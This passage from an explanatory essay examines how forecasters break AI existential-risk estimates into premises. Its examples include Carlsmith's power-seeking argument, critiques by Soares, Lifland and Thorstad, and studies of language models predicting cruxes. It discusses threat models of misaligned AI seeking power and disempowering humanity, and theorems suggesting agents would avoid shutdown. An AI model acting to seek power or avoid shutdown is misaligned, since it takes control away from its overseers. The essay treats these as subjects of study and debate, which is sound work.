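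### Conditional trees

The institute also asked experts for cruxes one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then for an event, at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that estimate. The interviewee could then suppose that the event had happened and name another, which added a branch to the tree.

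Unlike a chain, a conditional tree also includes the expert's estimate of the risk if the event doesn't happen, so it accounts for alternative paths. The estimates along all the branches must average to the overall estimate, as Maya's did.

The researchers turned the experts' events into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates. They compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025).

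The most informative event was AI causing deaths on a large scale and society failing to respond effectively. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best question from the websites scored 0.28%. The second most informative, at 3.6%, was AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting. Growth in revenue from deep learning, dangerous power-seeking by an AI, and the feasibility of a pathogen that could wipe out humanity each scored between 1% and 2%.

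These results are encouraging for written premises. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him most about his premises on high-impact failures and disempowerment. Combined, those premises are close to the question of whether AI will cause mass deaths without an effective response, so in this case the disagreement pointed toward a good question.

But only eight people rated the questions, so one or two of them could have changed the averages a lot. The websites' users had also made their questions popular for reasons other than informativeness, so the comparison mainly shows that asking for cruxes deliberately helps. It doesn't show that drawing a tree works better than listing premises and asking the same thing about each. The interviewed experts also tended to find questions about alignment more informative than the superforecasters did, so a tree that works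 for one group may be a poor guide to what would persuade the other.

### Can a language model name its cruxes in advance?

People who write down premises before arguing are predicting which points will decide the argument. That prediction is hard to test on people because nobody can argue the same question nine times from scratch, but a language model can. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026), Reber, Reber and colleagues asked models to name the facts on which their forecasts would disagree, then compared those with the facts on which the forecasts actually disagreed.

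For 59 college basketball games, a model read three scouting reports on each team and listed the cruxes it expected. It also wrote nine forecasts of each game, each based on one report per team. The model compared every pair of forecasts and extracted factual questions on which the two differed. The researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each list, pooled them, and grouped those that amounted to the same question. Only 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, the figure rose to 39.2%.

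For 15 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. The gap also persisted in the basketball test with three other families of models.

The shuffle shows how much the lists would overlap if both came from the same pool of questions. Scoring below it doesn't mean the models predicted their cruxes worse than chance, since a list of random facts about basketball would also score far below it. The result shows that the models expected to disagree about different things from those they later disagreed about, but it doesn't show that having no list would have been better.

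The facts that divided the forecasts were also not always important. In one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but one later disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Settling that might hardly change the odds. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so their test can't distinguish a model that missed a decisive question from one that missed a trivial one. The main models were small, and on Metaculus the model that named the cruxes hadn't seen the web searches behind the forecasts.

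Vague wording explains only part of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the gap between the overlap and the shuffled figure shrank by about a third. It helped more to have the model write one forecast and extract the cruxes from that, instead of listing them in advance. On Metaculus, the overlap was then no lower than the shuffled figure. In basketball it was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% after shuffling, and the extracted cruxes still missed most of what divided the nine.

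### How far cruxes move a market

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured whether cruxes mattered. They gave eight models recent news about 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket and asked for one crux per question that would be answered within a 30-day window. They scored each crux by comparing the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer came with the average in the 24 hours after. If prices are good probabilities and the answer caused the change, a model's average score estimates the value of information (VOI) of its cruxes.

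The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, about the value of a move from 50% to 57%. Picking a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007, about the value of a move from 50% to 55%. This is above zero because prices are always moving. Picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129, about the value of a move from 50% to 71%. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

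So these models could find only somewhat useful questions in advance. Stronger models tended to score higher, and models newer than those Dai and colleagues tested may do better. Hindsight is also an unfair standard, since some of the biggest price moves came from events nobody could have foreseen.

Claude's cruxes contained useful information. When Dai and colleagues gave other models the answers to these cruxes, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176 (lower is better).

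Small differences in wording could greatly change how useful a question was. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken most of the news into account, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. Two people could therefore agree that "progress in the investigation" is a crux, and one of them could still easily write a nearly worthless question about it while the other wrote a good one.

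### What this means for people

Neither study tested people, who may predict what would change their minds better than a small language model predicts its future output. Still, the adversarial collaboration suggests that people have a similar problem. Even after the researchers had picked the most promising of about 250 ideas, six of the 37 questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group. The six included questions about near-term economic growth and whether AI would become a partisan issue, both common topics in debates about AI risk.

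Bad wording sometimes hid what would change people's minds. Both groups cared whether AIs with very different goals would tend to seek power, but published demonstrations of this by 2030 would not have changed the median person's mind in either group. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce.

People may also wrongly predict how an answer would change their beliefs. The VOI figures for AI risk rest on what participants said they would believe once a question was answered, and most of those questions are still open. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory held, which is useful but isn't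 the clean change of mind that resolving a crux is supposed to produce.

Writing premises down before arguing can still help people find cruxes, as long as they treat the list as a first draft. The language-model results suggest adding to the list after several people have argued the question separately, because their finished arguments may differ on a point nobody listed. Each premise also needs a date by which someone could check it and an estimate of the risk if it turns out false. Carlsmith gave all his premises the same distant date, 2070, and didn't separately estimate how much risk would remain if each one failed.

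## Can critics test each premise without accepting the whole framing?

Anyone who thinks one of Carlsmith's probabilities is wrong can change it and multiply again. It is less obvious what to do if the probabilities seem fine but the list of premises doesn't. A critic might think the list leaves out an important way for things to go wrong, or that it should focus on how humanity could keep control instead of how control could be lost. Writing premises down would be much less useful if it led people to argue about the probabilities and forget to question the list.

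### Soares and the conditions for survival

Nate Soares, who put the risk above 77%, objected to the figures as well as the list of premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he disputes the 40% for disempowerment, which assumes that AI systems have already done about a trillion dollars of damage. Soares thinks few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he doubts that people will have a big failure to learn from. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising the figure. Doubling it to 80% would double the product, to about 10%.

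Another objection started with the probability of one premise but ended up challenging the list of premises itself. Carlsmith's third premise concerns dangerous systems that still look attractive to deploy. Soares expects people to deploy systems that look plainly unsafe, for example because a state has already copied the code and is using it recklessly. Carlsmith called this "pretty imaginable". Changing the probability of the third premise can't account for this scenario, because the catastrophe could still happen if the premise were false.

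Soares's main complaint about the method is that the number of premises largely determines the answer. He argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so six premises lead to about 1.6% and three lead to 12.5%. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. But Carlsmith's two versions both gave 5%, though he was trying to make them agree, and other reviewers who used the same six premises put the overall risk anywhere from 0.00002% to 65%.

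Soares also tried the experiment on himself. He had got 77% with three premises and guessed that six would give him less. His six figures were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He had given two of the three original premises 95% each, and when he split them, the parts of each multiplied to about 90%. Critics of chains predict that splitting premises lowers the result, as it did here. However, he chose figures in steps of 5%, so each of these drops was the smallest he could have recorded, and he knew which result he expected.

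Soares's most interesting objection is that Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe depend on six things, while survival needs only one of them to fail. Carlsmith had also restated the argument in terms of things going well, but in that version too, a single piece of good luck is enough. Soares pointed out that if people try to appear uncertain by giving each premise even odds, the probability of catastrophe comes out at 1 in 64 in the original version, and the probability of things going well comes out at 63 in 64 in the positive one. Carlsmith replied that he had written the positive version to deal with a different bias, in which people think it virtuous to be skeptical and give a low probability to whatever claim they are shown.

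Soares then sketched a list of conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. To survive to 2070, he suggested, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these weren't his own figures. He wanted Carlsmith to reconcile the chain of premises for catastrophe with the one for survival.

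Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Survival, like catastrophe, could therefore happen in ways the list leaves out, so 22.5% is at best a lower bound on its probability, just as 5% is for catastrophe. A reader who accepted both sets of figures would know only that the risk was between 5% and 77.5%.

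Carlsmith also rejected any general rule about how many premises to use. He said some predictions do need many things to happen, such as the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. But if one cause lies behind several premises, a good list should name it. A list about Trump might begin with whether he was a really effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested a sudden jump in AI abilities, general incompetence in how civilization responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. He hoped to try versions of the argument built on causes like these. None of the three is on his own list, so this is a bigger concession than revising one figure.

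### Lifland and win conditions

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, used board games to explain a similar worry. Good players try to reach win conditions, positions from which they would be fairly confident of winning. Lifland wanted to ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI that takes over. Carlsmith instead used his premises to ask how likely a catastrophe is, and Lifland thought this framing would lower everyone's probability estimates.

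Lifland suspected that the wording of Carlsmith's premises, though it shouldn't matter in principle, would lead readers to picture one AI system, or one set of them, and forget how many other people could build their own. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying an AI that takes over. A reader who pictures only one developer will think the danger is small, but the chance that at least one of the 20 deploys such an AI is 64%. Some premises may therefore deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

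Carlsmith agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which no one deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would be too broad, because people might misuse well-behaved AI or an unrelated disaster might strike. Lifland answered that one could set those problems aside and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

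Like Soares, Lifland objected that the premises leave out systems that don't look attractive to deploy. He still gave a probability for all six premises and reached an overall estimate of 30%, so a critic can believe that a list is biased and still use it to show how much he disagrees. We can't infer from his answers what estimate he would have given if he had started from win conditions.

### Thorstad and the claim behind the fourth premise

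The philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate was by far the lowest among the named reviewers, has since taken a different approach in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He keeps the six premises and asks whether anyone has given good reason to believe the fourth, that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways.

His real target is instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so AIs with many different goals will tend to seek it. This claim isn't on the list, but people use it to support the fourth premise directly. They also use it to support the third, on the grounds that it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve.

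Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

The first claim doesn't establish the second, let alone the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

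Thorstad argues that the usual evidence falls well short of supporting the third claim. Researchers have trained simple agents that learned the wrong goal, such as one that hoarded keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad thinks this is less likely in systems trained on a large share of human knowledge. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do because, as Thorstad says, announcing a plan to disempower humanity would hardly help a system carry it out.

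His criticism of a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and others is stronger. The theorem counts the ways of assigning rewards to the situations an agent could end up in. Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room and stay in one of two corners. If the three outcomes are worth one, two and three points in some order, the best one is a corner of the room in two thirds of the orders. By this sort of counting, most agents would avoid shutdown.

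Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Counting states in the same way now implies that most agents would go to Dreamland. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because everything in Dreamland is much the same, then counting states doesn't tell us much about what agents will do. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he also criticizes a theorem that Soares co-wrote.

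Thorstad states each premise unconditionally, whereas Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth is the probability of high-impact failures if the first three premises are true. The argument is still valid, since the catastrophe follows if all six claims are true, but the change affects the probabilities. On Carlsmith's own figures, the fourth premise's unconditional probability could be as low as 14%, the product of his first four figures. A critic who persuaded us that it was only 14% likely might therefore not have contradicted Carlsmith. And anyone who multiplied six unconditional probabilities would repeat Maya's mistake about the camping trip.

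The change also makes it harder to see which premise a piece of evidence bears on. GPT-4o's good behavior is some reason to doubt that alignment is so difficult. A forecaster who gives the third premise a lower probability for that reason, and then assumes it is true when estimating the fourth, can't count the same evidence at full strength against the fourth.

Thorstad offers no new probability, and a premise can be likely even if the arguments for it are incomplete. The fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, but Thorstad wants proof that a wide range of agents would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the later premises need this stronger claim. Still, Carlsmith has conceded something close to the point about the bank, writing that arguments like his rarely examine the trade-offs an AI would face when deciding whether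 to seek power, and that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of this.

### The dispute over 80%

Written figures also make it easier to catch a misquotation. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Yudkowsky mocked Carlsmith's 5% as a multiple-stage fallacy that gave "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, quoted the report to show that the 80% was actually for *strong incentives* to build systems that meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, a much narrower claim. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

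Greenblatt agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy, since he thought AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build exactly the kind of system Carlsmith describes. He gave the premise that such incentives will exist a probability of 90%. Another commenter offered to bet against that figure, proposing that spending over $1 billion a year on building such systems should count as a strong incentive. Greenblatt had meant something much larger, at the time when such systems became feasible, and he was allowing for the possibility that some other kind of AI would be more competitive by then. On reflection he raised his estimate to about 95%. Someone else complained that the report barely indicates what "strong" means.

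Greenblatt could correct Yudkowsky because Carlsmith had written the premise down, and the dispute that followed showed how vague the premise was. But raising its probability from 80% to 100% would increase the product of Carlsmith's probabilities only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Yudkowsky's broader charge was that people at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things because they sounded moderate, and correcting one premise could not settle that. John Wentworth defended him by saying that Yudkowsky was citing the report as an example of systematically bad thinking, not just of a wrong answer. Another commenter replied that it is easy to call a mistake obvious in hindsight, and that this one had not been obvious to him at the time.

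### Bentham's Bulldog's five premises

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI risk is low by listing five things that might save humanity. The blogger estimates the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have failed.

| What might save humanity | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27% |
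| More sophisticated methods prevent it | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut the AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* in reply. He accuses the blogger of all three mistakes Yudkowsky described: updating too little on the earlier premises, leaving out alternative paths, and choosing middling probabilities.

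His best evidence for the first mistake is in the third row, which applies only if ordinary training has failed. One of the blogger's reasons for optimism there is that people can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but that is the training the row assumes has failed. Harms asks whether it would be more natural to merge the second and third rows and put the chance that some alignment method works at 91%. This doesn't change the product, because 30% of 30% is 9%. But a reader who accepted 70% twice without much thought might well object to 91%.

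Harms also uses the blogger's own arithmetic against the fourth row. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Bentham's Bulldog had written that five things with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Replacing the 60% with 33% would raise the final risk to about 4.4%. This list resembles Soares's list for survival and calls for the same caution. The 80% figures are illustrative, and people who had already noticed a dangerous AI, united against it and beaten it might be far more than 80% likely to ban the technology.

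Harms lists deliberate misuse, a single rogue AI among many well-behaved ones, and a gradual loss of power as people struggle to compete with machines as alternative paths. Bentham's Bulldog had himself put the risk from misuse at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment, so by his own estimates the 2.6% greatly understates the total danger from AI.

Harms would replace the five premises with two: humanity might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a near miss scares people off, and if it does, things might turn out fine. The blogger's original figures imply a risk of about 2.9% if people build superintelligent agents. Harms thinks anyone who puts that risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Merging the premises reduces the disagreement to a single number that both of them can discuss, though it doesn't prove Harms right.

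Bentham's Bulldog, anticipating the charge of fallacy, also contrasted his chain with Silver's. He argued that a Trump who had survived three stages would very probably survive the rest, whereas misaligned AI agents that arrived without a near miss would still be far from certain to kill everyone. That is a reasonable defense of the last row, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning appears again in the third. A commenter on Harms's post also defended the low estimate, citing a survey of AI experts with a median of 5%, but the survey supports the number more than it supports the blogger's reasoning.

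The two men also corresponded, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that Harms had paraphrased all five premises accurately. He explained, for example, that the first covers the very distant future and not just this century. Even so, Harms seems to have misread the second. He spent much of his reply attacking RLHF, a method that trains an AI on human judgments of its answers, because Bentham's Bulldog had used that term. A reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably meant ordinary alignment methods, not just RLHF, and Harms added a note admitting that much of his criticism might fail.

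### Does a list protect its own framing?

The strongest objection to writing out premises is that it encourages people to criticize those premises and overlook how the author chose them. Eleven of the twelve reviewers whose answers Carlsmith published worked within his six premises, including Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worried that such a list might push estimates down. Commenters argued at length over one premise's 80% probability, though raising it to 100% would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the product. Putting a probability beside every premise can also make a list look complete, and multiplying those probabilities will not show whether anything is missing.

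Defenders can answer that critics can replace a framing once someone has stated it. Soares could turn Carlsmith's argument around because he could see that it treated the failure of any one premise as enough for survival. The list's wording made clear what it included, so Lifland could name a case that it excluded. Carlsmith also says that he focuses less than some people do on an extremely rapid rise in AI abilities, or on one actor coming to dominate the world, which the six premises alone wouldn't reveal. Readers who expect either therefore know that the list may not suit them.

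A direct estimate also has a framing. The person making it may, for example, be picturing one AI system when there will be hundreds, but other people have to ask what that picture is before they can correct it.

This is a good reason to state a framing, but a writer can do so in an ordinary essay without giving every premise a probability. Replacing a list of premises also takes much more work and knowledge than changing a number. Soares had spent years on the subject, and he still left his survival list as a sketch with figures he didn't believe. Carlsmith said he would like to work out a version he could endorse and the probabilities he would give it. Authors could make such alternatives more common by asking reviewers to write down their own premises before seeing the official list.

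## What is gained by asking for a direct estimate as well?

Reviewers who write down their own premises before seeing the official list could first write down how likely they think the conclusion is. They would then estimate the probability of each premise in the chain, multiply the probabilities, and compare the product with their direct estimate. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 5%, they need to explain the difference. Perhaps a premise deserves a higher probability, the list leaves out a path to the conclusion, or the direct estimate was careless.

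A forecaster can compare the direct estimate with the one calculated from the premises without first deciding which is more accurate, which the experiments haven't settled for long chains. But the comparison only works if both estimates are for the same question and the forecaster didn't derive one from the other.

### Making the numbers comparable

Suppose Maya writes down a 45% chance of going camping before she thinks about the weather or Tom. Her chain then gives 36%. She may have been too hopeful about everything going right, or her 45% may have included the chance that it rains and she goes anyway in a borrowed camper van.

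She can find out by estimating, without multiplying, the probability that both days are dry and Tom comes along. If she says 36%, her chain fits her judgment, and the other nine points are the chance of a trip in the rain. If she says 45%, she is contradicting herself, because she has just calculated 36% for the same event.

The same two direct questions apply to Carlsmith's argument. The first is how likely all six premises are to be true by 2070. A consistent forecaster's answer equals the product. The second is how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 in any way. The difference between the two answers is the probability of the alternative paths. Lifland comes close to answering both, with estimates of 30% and 35–40%, although the second could also include the risk from people deliberately misusing AI.

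The direct estimate also has to cover the same period as the premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares indicates that he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070. A direct estimate for "this century" would include those later arrivals, so nobody could tell how much of a gap between the two estimates came from the extra decades.

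Many people find it hard to produce a probability for such a big question from nothing. The questionnaire that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers suggests one way to define it. Imagine that you can win $10,000 either if the event happens or if a ten-sided die comes up 1. If you would rather bet on the die, you think the event is less than 10% likely. A 20-sided die tests for 5%, and a few such comparisons give a direct estimate without mentioning any premises. (It would be hard to enjoy winning a bet on the end of humanity, so the forecaster has to ignore that part.)

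### Which number should come first?

A direct estimate made after the chain is hardly independent, because someone who has just calculated 5% knows which answer would look consistent. Even a forecaster who doesn't care about consistency may stay too close to a number she has just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Carlsmith's reviewers had an especially strong anchor, because they had read all his figures before giving their own.

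Asking for the direct estimate first keeps the premise probabilities from influencing it, but it may bias those probabilities. A forecaster who has written down 20% can easily choose premise probabilities that multiply to about 20% without meaning to.

A survey could ask a random half of its respondents for the direct estimate first and the rest for the chain first. The first answers from each half would show how the two methods differ when neither has influenced the other. But because those answers would come from different people, they couldn't reveal a contradiction in any one person's thinking. A forecaster working alone could write down a direct estimate, put it away for a few weeks, and then build the chain.

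A direct estimate made before reading the argument may ignore something important, so it is worth asking again at the end. The second estimate can be better informed, but it is no longer an independent check on the product.

### What the reviewers' totals show

Carlsmith's reviewers gave an overall probability as well as probabilities for the premises. Nine of the ten who gave definite figures stated totals that equal, or nearly equal, the product of their premise probabilities. Levinstein's premises, for example, multiply to 11.4%, and he stated 12%. Thorstad's total and product are both 0.00002%, a figure he is very unlikely to have reached by intuition. These nine probably calculated their totals by multiplying, in which case the totals provide no independent check.

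The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo. His six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and also thought pessimists deserved at least a little deference.

No single premise can account for his gap. Even if he raised alignment difficulty from 75% to 100%, the product would be only 58%. If he kept his 77% for timelines, the other five premises would have to average about 97% for the product to reach 65%.

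Alternative paths could also explain the gap, but they would have to be common. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 56% chance that at least one premise is false, and 23 of those 56 points are cases where the systems aren't feasible by 2070. A catastrophe of this kind is unlikely in those cases, so it would have to happen in nearly two thirds of the remaining 33 points to make up the missing 21. Kokotajlo may have had in mind some combination of alternative paths and higher probabilities for the premises. A reader who saw only his premises, or only his direct estimate of 65%, wouldn't know there was a gap to explain.

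Most of the superforecasters who reviewed the report in September 2022 seem to have multiplied to get their totals too. Seventeen of them, not counting one who answered everything twice, gave figures for all six premises and a definite total. For 13 of them, the total matches the product of the six figures, apart from rounding. The table shows the other four.

| Superforecaster | Product of premises | Stated total |
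|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The first gap comes from the forecaster who seems to have mistaken the last premise for a question about the overall risk. The second forecaster gave 15% for both disempowerment and the total, and so may also have misread a conditional question as an overall one. The third gap could be a real difference between a direct estimate and a product, or an allowance for alternative paths.

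Alternative paths can't explain the last gap, because they can only raise the total probability above the product. This forecaster has to lower a premise or raise the direct estimate of 12%.

In these four cases, the direct estimate was useful mainly for catching possible misunderstandings and inconsistencies. This benefit is modest but real, because a misread premise can change the product by a factor of several hundred.

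Soares said that his product, 77%, seemed "a bit too low", but he didn't give a second number, so we don't know how much he would raise it. He suspected that he hadn't properly corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy in such quick estimates, and he also expected some catastrophes that didn't satisfy all three premises. Besides the deployment of systems that look plainly unsafe, Carlsmith suggested one such path in which alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway.

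### The question Good Judgment asked

Good Judgment came closest to asking for the comparison outright, by adding a question about the multiple-stage fallacy that the earlier reviewers hadn't received. It explained how a list of premises might lower estimates, then asked its reviewers whether the product of their figures differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

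The direct estimate was supposed to be the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises are true. This was a good choice because the product of the premises' probabilities covers the same event and date, so alternative paths to catastrophe couldn't explain a difference between the two estimates.

The timing was worse, because the question came in the last section of the survey, after the forecasters had worked through the premises, and asked what they *would* have said. Its wording also revealed which direction critics expected. Forecasters might say there was no difference in order to look consistent, or take the hint and say that a direct estimate would have been higher. Good Judgment could have avoided both problems by asking for a direct estimate on the first page.

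The published summary quotes the question but doesn't include a tally of the answers. Four of the 21 forecasters also declined to make their reviews public, including AI expert 4, whose total was about 700 times the product. The forecasters' stated totals are therefore easier to compare than their answers to the question.

### Do the group's figures conflict?

The superforecasters' group figures from May 2023 seem to show a large gap between multiplied and direct estimates. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the overall risk was 1%. Asked separately about a catastrophe from losing control of AGI, they gave 6%. These figures might suggest that forecasters give lower answers the more a question resembles a chain.

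But the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 20%, and a third gives them 20% each. Their products are 20%, 20% and 4%, so the median product is 20%. The median answer for each premise is also 20%, but multiplying those two medians gives 4%. The two group figures differ by a factor of five, about the same as the gap between 0.2% and 1%, even though every forecaster is consistent.

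The same comparison for September 2022 gives the opposite result. The medians multiplied to 0.9%, while the median total was 0.3%. Calculating each person's product before taking the median removes most of the discrepancy. For the 17 forecasters with complete answers, the median product is 0.2% and the median total is 0.3%.

The 6% estimate covers the period up to 2200 instead of 2070, and it assumes that AGI exists by 2070, which the group thought only 40% likely. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity then loses control of it with catastrophic results by 2200. The remaining difference from 1% could come from the extra 130 years, from the difference between AGI and the systems Carlsmith describes, or from paths that his premises leave out. The multiple-stage fallacy might also explain some of it, but it's impossible to tell how much from these figures.

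### How Carlsmith found a gap in his own numbers

Carlsmith made the most useful comparison himself when he found that he didn't believe the 92% chance of safety that his figures implied once the systems were feasible. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, gives his revised estimate as above 10%. If he left timelines at 65%, that implies a risk of at least 15% given such systems.

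He was directly checking part of the chain rather than the whole conclusion. This can be easier because the forecaster can suppose that the machines exist and ask what happens next, without also guessing when they will arrive. The same check works after every premise. The table shows what Carlsmith's original figures imply.

| Premises assumed true | Chance that all the remaining ones are true |
|---|---|
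| Timelines | 8% |
| Timelines and incentives | 10% |
| The first three | 25% |
| The first four | 38% |
| The first five | 95% |

A forecaster using this method would cover the right-hand column and estimate each figure directly. Suppose she agrees with the 25% in the third row but thinks the 8% in the first row is much too low. The later premises are probably not the problem, so she should look again at the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty, and at ways a catastrophe could happen even if either is false.

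In 2023, Carlsmith said he thought his original number had been too low because he had accepted the arguments about AI in the abstract while some part of him still expected life to go on as normal. In his example, there is an 80% chance that a future AI model will be "scary smart". If you would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model, and at 10% after seeing a less impressive one, your estimate today should be 42%. But if the scary smart model seems so distant that you use 20% instead of 50%, you will get 18%.

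The mistake in Yudkowsky's first complaint about chains can also affect a direct estimate if the forecaster never really pictures the machines. A direct estimate and the product of the premises' probabilities may therefore agree because both are too low, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Carlsmith also considered whether he should trust his future fear. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that boarding a plane will make a crash feel more likely, but shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith said the choice was a judgment call, but he usually trusted his future self more, who would have seen much more evidence.

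The new evidence is a good reason to defer to someone who has actually seen the machine, but a weaker reason to defer to a present guess about how that person will feel, since the guess includes none of that evidence. Imagining the future showed Carlsmith that his numbers and his expectations didn't fit together, but not which was wrong. He could have kept his original 5% overall risk alongside a 15% risk given such systems by cutting his figure for timelines to about 33%, but he raised the overall risk instead.

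Like the skeptics, Carlsmith started with a low estimate in 2021, which limited how far he could expect to move. He could give at most a 50% chance to ever doubling his 5%. When he later changed his mind, he asked whether he had received such worrying evidence since then. He wrote that perhaps he had, but that he might instead have been wrong in 2021.

### An estimate from eleven claims

Forecasters can also find the product of their probabilities much too high. In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the risk from AI using eleven claims collected by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about that risk. Each claim is a reason not to expect doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that people can solve superintelligence alignment. Shapira thinks anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one.

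The writer assigned probabilities to most of the claims, combined them in a flowchart, and got 37.5%. (One version of the post has 31%.) This seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three discounts. He used 0.75 because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, 0.2 because superforecasters give low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem very worried. The result was 3.38%.

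Before he started, he believed the risk was between 1% and 5%. He disclosed this and warned readers that such a convenient result can be a sign of confirmation bias. His prior belief was in effect a direct estimate, and his chain gave a number roughly ten times as high. He dealt with the gap by shrinking the total instead of asking which of his answers about the claims was wrong.

One commenter objected that the discounts largely determined the answer. Together they multiply any starting figure by 0.09, so the result could never exceed 9%, however likely the writer thought the claims were. The commenter also suspected that the writer might have chosen different discounts if the first part had given a different figure.

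He also called the discounts Bayes factors but applied them to a probability, when Bayes factors multiply odds. A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of about 5.1%, which is about one and a half times his estimate.

In 2026 he wrote that this way of adjusting his estimate had been completely wrong. New evidence had raised the figure from the claims only slightly, from 37.5% to 42.2%. He dropped two of the discounts and replaced the third with an average in which the superforecasters had 60% of the weight:

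0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%

His final estimate had grown fivefold, mostly because he had changed how he reconciled the numbers. The 0.88% also came from a different question, whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050. Such an event might not lead to extinction, and humanity could permanently lose control without one.

The writer acknowledged that his 60% weight was largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given about 5% instead of 17%.

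### What to do about a gap

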